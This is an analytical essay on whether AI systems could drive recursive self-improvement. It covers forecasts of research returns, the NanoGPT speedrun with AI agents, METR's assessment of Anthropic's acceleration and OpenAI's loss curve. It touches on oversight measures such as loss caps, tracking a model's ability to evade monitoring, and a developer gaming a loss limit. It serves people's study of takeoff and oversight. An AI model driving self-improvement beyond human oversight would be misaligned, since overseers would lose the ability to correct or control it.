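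Anthropic's newer data are weak evidence of foresight for the same reason. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, describes three unreleased models on Anthropic's curve. The latest, from November, has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Anthropic's best public model. We would expect this if Kaplan's claim is right. But Anthropic published the losses and scores together, after training, so outsiders can't tell whether it had forecast the scores from the losses.

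### Forecasting when a loop would sustain itself

For self-improvement, the quantity to forecast is r, the returns to software research, and the scale at which it passes 1.

Suppose a laboratory measures r with research agents trained on 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and finds 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. A straight line through these points reaches 1 at 10^27, so the small runs reveal the hardware requirement in advance, though perhaps not very precisely. If each measurement has a standard error of 0.1, the 95% range for r at 10^27 runs from 0.7 to 1.3. Narrowing that range to between 0.94 and 1.06 would require a standard error of 0.02, and therefore 25 times as many measurements. Existing estimates of r are far less precise than the measurements in either case.

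Suppose that r rises above 0.7 only when agents can invent new training methods, and that no agent trained with less than 10^27 FLOP can do so. The laboratory measures 0.7 at every rung below that scale, and then r jumps to 1.2. Its measurements before the jump would have been the same if r were going to stay at 0.7 forever. More precise measurements would not have helped, because the two cases differ only at scales the laboratory had not yet tried.

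Many success rates that appear to be zero are just very small, however, and those can be forecast. Suppose an agent's chance of inventing a useful method in one attempt is one in ten million at the first rung and rises tenfold at each rung after that. A laboratory that makes 1,000 attempts at each rung will probably see no successes until the fourth or fifth, and the ability will seem to appear suddenly. If it made 100 million attempts at the first rung, it would see about ten successes and could then measure the trend. Hu and colleagues (2023) did this for programming problems by sampling from small models until they got a correct answer. They predicted the score of a model with 2.4 billion parameters very accurately before training it.

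Programming problems suit this method because a computer can check each answer at almost no cost. To check a new training technique, however, a laboratory has to train a model with it. At $100 per check, 100 million attempts would cost $10 billion. The laboratory could save money by having a model reject the worst ideas first, but a model that has never produced a good idea may not recognise one. Forecasting a rare research ability could therefore take so much experimental compute that building the large model and testing it would be cheaper.

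Fine-tuning offers another way to detect an ability early. A laboratory could train small agents on records of successful research and test whether the ability to invent methods then appeared at a smaller scale. With the fourfold range that Snell and colleagues reached, the laboratory would have some warning of what the next model could do, but not the one after it.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best public record of people and agents improving the same training run is the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed loss on eight H100s as fast as they can. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup on the same chips.

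In April, METR (2026) classified each speedrun record by how original it was and where the idea came from. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas 3.0 times, and ideas invented in the speedrun 1.6 times. On a logarithmic scale, invented ideas account for only about 14% of the progress. That weakens the speedrun as evidence that software can keep improving on fixed hardware, because most of the ideas came from a field whose supply of compute was growing quickly.

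Invention became more common, accounting for one of the first 20 records and a third of those after that. The early invention was Muon, which developers later used in far larger models such as Kimi K2. So at least one valuable method came from a test on eight chips and held up at large scale.

Official records credit four of the 77 improvements to AI agents, each working with a human partner. METR judged none of the four to be a deep idea, though one agent noticed that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting for months. METR cautions that this doesn't show agents have only shallow ideas, because recent human records were much the same. Nobody knows how many attempts the agents made, how much compute they used, or how closely people directed them. In a later note, METR (2026) adds that people mostly report such contributions when they succeed.

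To get a rough estimate of the human effort, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each record, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Both methods gave about 16 hours for each 1% of speedup, most of it spent on ideas that failed. A 31-fold speedup is about 345 such steps, or 5,500 hours, less than three years of work for one person. METR calls the figure very uncertain.

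Agents have since done better on a related contest, in which entrants try to use fewer training steps and may change little besides the procedure for adjusting the parameters. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that in May, agents based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. Both beat the human record of 2,990 steps, and Opus reached 2,930. They used about 14,000 chip-hours on H200s, half a percent of the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3.

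People have since lowered their record to 2,600 steps. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 18 models in 153 unsupervised runs, starting from 3,290 steps. Claude Fable 5 closed 41% of the gap to the human record in one day and 82% in nearly nine. GPT-5.5 closed only 8%, reaching 3,234 steps in about a day, although it had beaten 2,990 in May. The difference probably reflects the larger budget in May and what the agents had to start from. An agent's score depends heavily on its compute and set-up, and a comparison that changes both at once cannot show which one mattered.

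The speedrun is also too small to reveal a threshold. An agent that improves a model of 124 million parameters may not help with one a thousand times larger, where the problems are different. A better NanoGPT also does not make the agent smarter, so the speedrun measures only one part of the self-improvement loop.

### Separating compute from chip generation

A better experiment would keep the research agent the same and vary its hardware. The design of METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), which varied the model instead, would work for this. Participants had eight hours to speed up a training program, with an AI model assigned at random. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Claude Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

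A laboratory would freeze one agent, give it a fixed allowance of tokens, and run it on separate machines so that its speed did not vary. The agent would look for changes that reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss. The laboratory would randomly assign each run an experiment budget, such as 10^20, 10^22 or 10^24 FLOP, and hardware, such as H100 servers, GB200 racks or Vera Rubin racks. It would measure budgets by the calculations the chips actually performed, because advertised speeds assume conditions that few programs meet. At the end, it would test every discovery in the same larger training run.

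The claims about hardware predict different results:

| Claim | Same budget on newer chips | Larger budget on the same chips |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity: the loop needs enough compute | No difference | Better discoveries |
| Type: the loop needs certain chip features | Better discoveries | Little help on older chips |
| Discovery: some methods show up only in large experiments | No difference | New methods appear that small budgets never find |

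The first and last rows are hard to tell apart by results alone, so the laboratory would also have to look at the methods. If agents with small budgets found the same methods more slowly, compute only affected how quickly they found them. If they tried the winning methods and rejected them because of poor results, their experiments were too small. When agents find a method on the newest racks, the laboratory should also try it on older servers, since new chips might be needed to discover the method but not to use it.

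The agent's experience is one source of bias. It has probably read a lot of code for H100s and very little for Vera Rubin, so it may use the new racks badly. Engineers could reduce this bias by giving it well-tuned software for every system.

Cost is a greater obstacle. Suppose identical runs typically differ in their results by a factor of 1.5. The laboratory would then need roughly 80 runs on each of two chips to reliably detect a 20% difference between them. With H100s at $2 an hour, running at 40% of their top speed, 80 runs of 10^22 FLOP would cost about $1.1 million. At 10^24 FLOP they would cost $110 million, and that covers only one chip at one compute budget. A wealthy laboratory could afford that, but it could afford far fewer runs at 10^26 FLOP, where a threshold might also lie.

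### A test that could start the loop

With a frozen agent, this experiment can't show whether the loop sustains itself. To test that, the laboratory would have to use the discoveries to train a better agent, have that agent do the research, and see whether the next improvement came sooner.

If r is close to 1, it would take many doublings of software efficiency to find out whether it is above or below 1. Each doubling takes 3.7% longer than the last if r is 0.95, and 3.3% less time if r is 1.05. No laboratory could measure such a difference over one doubling. The difference is plain by the tenth doubling, which takes 39% longer than the first in one case and 26% less time in the other. But by then the software is about 1,000 times as efficient as at the start, so a laboratory that waited for clear evidence would already have much of the improvement it was trying to assess.

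A strong loop is easier to recognise. If r is 1.5, the second doubling takes 21% less time than the first. A laboratory might notice that after two or three turns of the loop, but it would also have less time to act.

Laboratories can make the steps smaller. A model's loss falls gradually during a training run, so evaluators can pause at 0.74 and 0.72 before continuing to 0.70. Pachocki proposes a similar approach at a larger scale, in which each developer would agree not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan shares the aim, writing that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", but thinks loss alone is a poor limit.

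凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese summary, describes the problems Kaplan sees with a limit on loss. Such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Developers could change their training so that the measured loss got worse while the model stayed as strong. They might also shift to reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

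The last of these is closest to r. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much research AI does, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check the figures. Such records would show a loop getting stronger in ordinary work, without a special experiment. But they would cover only the scales the laboratory had already reached, so they could not reveal in advance a threshold at a larger scale.

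A laboratory can stop a test, cut off the agent's access to chips and delete the new model, but its researchers will still know which method worked and roughly how much compute it took.

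## What the acceleration of 2026 says about compute and takeoff speed

AI progress sped up in 2026 during the ordinary work of laboratories, which were gaining better AI researchers and more chips at the same time. The best public evidence comes from an outside assessment of Anthropic and the pretraining losses that OpenAI published in November. If AI caused most of the speedup, self-improvement has begun to accelerate without special hardware. If extra compute caused it, the pace of future progress depends on how fast laboratories can get more compute.

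### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators spent eleven weeks at the company, doing the work of roughly 2.5 full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that they did not try the unreleased models themselves.

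Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3 times or 3 times.

The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its other choices, such as the assumed distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or because its models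 are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

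Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, six times the speed-up that METR found for the company.

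Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of withholding "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing items. These matter most for a question about hardware. Readers have to take METR's word that no bottleneck is in sight, and they cannot tell whether that judgement assumes a growing supply of chips.

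### Tadepalli's case for research compute

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but laboratories also use compute to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that this second use explains much of the speed-up. If AI lets researchers produce more ideas, a sensible laboratory will also buy more compute to test them.

Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which L is research labour, both human and AI, and C is research compute:

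pace of software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive, so that effective labour, L, grows K-fold. The value of one more unit of compute is proportional to (L/C)^0.55, where C is the amount of compute, so it rises. If the price of compute stays the same, the laboratory should add compute until C has also grown K-fold, which brings the value back to its old level. Progress is then K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labour supplies 55% of the gain and compute 45%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary of the argument, applies this split to METR's 80%. It attributes 44% to AI and 36% to compute, and leaves the other 20% to other causes.

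For a twofold acceleration, METR's 80% corresponds to a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74. AI only had to make researchers 1.74 times as productive if research compute grew in step, compared with 2.7 times if AI produced the acceleration alone. If Anthropic had kept research compute on its earlier trend, the same 1.74-fold productivity gain would have made progress 1.6 times as fast instead of twice as fast.

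The split depends on Anthropic being able to buy any amount of extra compute at a constant price. Tadepalli accepts that this is probably false, because Anthropic must either find more chips or take them from training and paying customers. The table shows the same formula's results if the price of extra compute rises each time research compute doubles.

| Price after each doubling of research compute | Growth in compute when labour doubles | AI's share of the joint effect | AI's part of METR's 80% |
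|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.00 times | 55% | 44% |
| 1.5 times as high | 1.40 times | 72% | 57% |
| 2.5 times as high | 1.23 times | 81% | 64% |
| 4 times as high | 1.16 times | 85% | 68% |

Tadepalli thinks the steep price rises in the lower rows are unlikely. Anthropic may also have been slow to move chips to research, but AI would account for 80% of the joint effect only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Different weights could also increase AI's share, but spending data suggest weights that would reduce it. Ho and Whitfill's estimate that compute takes 59% to 75% of research spending would cut AI's part of METR's 80% to between 20% and 33%.

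Tadepalli's argument is weakest where it infers what Anthropic did from what it should have done. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But growth at a steady rate would not explain an acceleration, since Anthropic's compute was also growing quickly before October 2025. Tadepalli's argument requires research compute to have grown faster than before, either because total spending sped up or because research took a larger share of it. Anthropic has published a snapshot of how it divides its compute, which cannot show whether research compute began growing faster.

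Some of the disagreement may be about what to credit to AI. Tadepalli suggests that METR credited the extra experiments to AI because nobody would have run them without it. How they are credited makes no difference while a laboratory can buy chips freely, but it matters a great deal if a government limits research compute, a policy Tadepalli thinks the argument supports.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the 2026 acceleration is evidence against the strongest bottleneck views because research labour accelerated while compute did not. Tadepalli disputes that premise, and METR's finding about training compute does not settle the dispute.

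Even if Davidson is right about the premise, a doubling of the pace rules out only the lowest ceilings, because higher ones have little effect that early. Davidson thinks bottlenecks that take effect later were always the most plausible kind.

### Whether Anthropic was catching up

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist offered a different explanation in November 2026, suggesting that Anthropic's acceleration may simply be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year or more after OpenAI's. The best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in the middle or later part of 2024, when reasoning models arrived. That acceleration came from OpenAI's models and did not appear in Anthropic's at the time. Anthropic's rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, so the two doublings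 do not add up to a fourfold acceleration at the leading edge of the industry.

This reading would help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers. The baseline for Anthropic alone predates the company's gain, but the industry-wide baseline already includes OpenAI's.

Anthropic, however, released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before METR's start date for the acceleration. nostalgebraist's account therefore holds only if the large gains came once Anthropic used much more reinforcement learning, which is plausible but hard to check from outside. A similar doubling at two companies is also weak evidence of a shared cause, because OpenAI sped up before coding agents could have contributed much, while Anthropic had capable agents by the time of its own acceleration.

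Another possibility is that capabilities jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and then kept improving at the old pace. That model was far better than the ones before it, and a chart of Anthropic's public models alone is consistent with this explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that METR's data on unreleased models rule it out, because the later models continue along a steeper line.

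A jump combined with a smaller acceleration remains possible. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) refitted METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and found that the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one. Allowing ten weeks for Mythos to affect research raised this to 1.69. dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and only recently became twice as fast. The chart has too few models, and its error bars are too wide, to show which of these versions is right.

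If ability jumped, training compute could also help explain the change again. Suppose Anthropic's largest possible training run grows fourfold every year, but for a year the company releases only smaller models because they are cheaper to serve. When it then releases a model that uses the full amount, ability jumps, even though training compute kept growing at the same rate. METR's statement rules out faster growth, but dprkay points out that it may still be consistent with a model like Mythos having been on the long-run trend for training compute while models released around the same time were below it.

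### The break in OpenAI's loss

OpenAI's pretraining losses changed pace more sharply. Cotra, Denain and their colleague Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives a range of about four to ten times, depending on the fit.

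The acceleration may have come from a backlog of human research and unused compute at OpenAI, rather than from AI systems doing research. In *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, gw (2026) notes that OpenAI had widely known trouble scaling up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that the company solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used the compute it had accumulated in the meantime for a few training runs, each larger than the last. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra leave enough time for this, because outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four months. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but calls it the null hypothesis and thinks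 METR was wrong to leave it out.

A rough calculation suggests that such a backlog could be large enough. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a scaling law, that each tenfold increase in training compute cuts loss by a tenth. Going from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would then take about 50 times as much compute with no better methods. OpenAI's spending on compute grows threefold a year by You's estimate, or 27-fold in the three years after GPT-4. If chips also did twice as much calculation per dollar, compute would grow 54-fold. The scaling exponent is invented, so the close match is luck. But the example shows that a laboratory whose training runs had fallen behind its budget could produce a steep drop in loss without help from AI researchers.

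Part of the break might be a measurement artefact, as Toby Ord suspects. OpenAI reports the average loss per token, so a change in how models divide text into tokens could produce one. If a model has an average loss of 0.90 on a passage of 100 tokens, its total loss is 90. If a newer model divides the same passage into 115 shorter tokens and predicts it no better, the total is still 90, but the average falls to 0.78. That drop would be most of the difference in reported loss between GPT-4 and OpenAI's best models. Measuring loss per character would avoid this problem.

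Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, makes it less likely that the acceleration is purely an artefact. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss, though measured on different text, also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that OpenAI's curve was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. We would expect this if gw is right, since only a company that had stopped scaling would have a backlog to use up.

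The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index, which measure general ability, do not bend in early 2026 as OpenAI's loss does. In a note of 5 December, Megan Kinniment and colleagues at METR propose that a model's score depends both on how well it predicts each token and on how effectively it reasons over a long sequence of tokens. OpenAI's models could therefore have gained on benchmarks for years through better reasoning while their loss hardly moved, and in 2026 more of the gains could have come from better prediction. Under this explanation, a sevenfold change in the slope of the loss need not mean a sevenfold change in the pace of AI progress. METR presents it as a hypothesis in an unfinished update.

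### What the competing explanations imply for takeoff

One year at twice the old rate is consistent with both a steady pace and continued acceleration. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's pace should stay near twice the old one, and three years would bring six years of progress at the old rate. That is fast, but it is not a self-reinforcing takeoff. If METR is right about the cause, AI's contribution should keep growing as the models improve. If the pace were two, four and then eight times the old rate in successive years, the same three years would bring 14 years of progress.

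According to Tadepalli, a laboratory can double the pace again by doubling both its researchers' productivity and its research compute. With compute fixed, the researchers would have to become 3.5 times as productive. Whitfill and Wu's condition for an elasticity of 1 implies that software alone would keep accelerating only if the returns to software research, r, were above about 1.8. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, so a takeoff without more chips would be possible only with returns near the top of that range.

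A laboratory could get some of the extra compute by taking chips away from customers, but those will eventually run out, and it will have to buy the rest. Running the AI researchers is also becoming expensive. dprkay reads OpenAI's figures as showing that the tenth of its researchers who used the most tokens each used at least $7,500 worth a day by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier. dprkay thinks OpenAI can afford only a few more doublings, even if its true cost is a tenth of that price.

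Revenue may loosen this limit. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Better models bring in more money, which buys more chips for research. But this feedback loop is slower than a software loop because it depends on factories and power stations.

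gw's account implies a burst followed by a slowdown. Loss would fall quickly until OpenAI had used its accumulated compute, and then only as fast as new compute and new methods arrived. It also shows how progress can be abrupt without self-improvement. A laboratory that cannot use its chips well for two years, then fixes the problem, gets several years of growth in compute within months. The same thing could happen at a later stage, with AI researchers finding the fix.

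All of these observations were made while compute was growing, so even a speed-up due entirely to AI might not last if compute stopped growing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how growing compute can make new methods look more efficient than they would be without it. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the newer model with the older methods would take 10^26 FLOP, so the new methods appear to be 3.3 times as efficient. But some of the new methods work better at larger scale. If the company uses them with only 10^25 FLOP, the old methods need 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, so without extra compute the new methods are only 2.5 times as efficient.

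Davidson concludes that the bias is probably small, because companies measure progress every few months and compute grows little in that time. In this example, though, correcting for the bias lowers r by about a quarter. That would hardly matter if r were 3, but an r of 1.2 would fall to 0.9, and progress on fixed hardware would slow down instead of speeding up.

### New chips and more chips

The break in OpenAI's loss roughly coincides with a new generation of chips. In December 2025 OpenAI said it trained its models on H100s, H200s and GB200 racks. When it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, the month of the break in METR's fit, it said it had trained the model on GB200 racks. Someone who believes that self-improvement needs large linked groups of chips could point to 2026 as the year the hardware arrived.

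But the timing fits other explanations equally well. The racks also brought far more compute, and they arrived as OpenAI was solving its pretraining problems. OpenAI was already training with GB200 racks in 2025, when loss was still falling slowly, so the racks alone were evidently not enough.

The type claim is harder to apply to Anthropic, which uses Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips as well as NVIDIA's. Amazon announced in October 2025 that a cluster of nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips was running and that Anthropic was using it. METR measures the acceleration from that same month, but this was too late for the new cluster to have contributed much to the models Anthropic released that autumn. Google had been linking thousands of TPUs into single groups for years, and Anthropic had been using TPUs since at least 2023. If the acceleration depended on large linked groups of chips, Anthropic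 should have benefited from them sooner.

METR's finding about training compute does not rule out that the type of chip matters. A laboratory could keep its training compute growing at the old rate while moving reinforcement learning to chips with more memory and faster links. Its agents would then finish long tasks sooner, and it could complete more rounds of research in a year. Neither a count of FLOP nor Tadepalli's C would capture this effect.

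Public figures on chip supply do not separate the amount of compute from how the chips are linked. Epoch AI estimates from data centre power capacity that OpenAI has about 1.7 million "H100-equivalents", and says that Anthropic had significantly less at the end of 2025. This unit is useful for comparing how much compute companies have, but it does not show how many of the chips are in 72-chip racks. A laboratory that replaces 100,000 H100s with 100,000 GB200 chips gets about two and a half times as much 16-bit calculation and linked groups nine times as large. If its models then reach lower losses, comparing them with the earlier losses cannot show which of the two changes was responsible.
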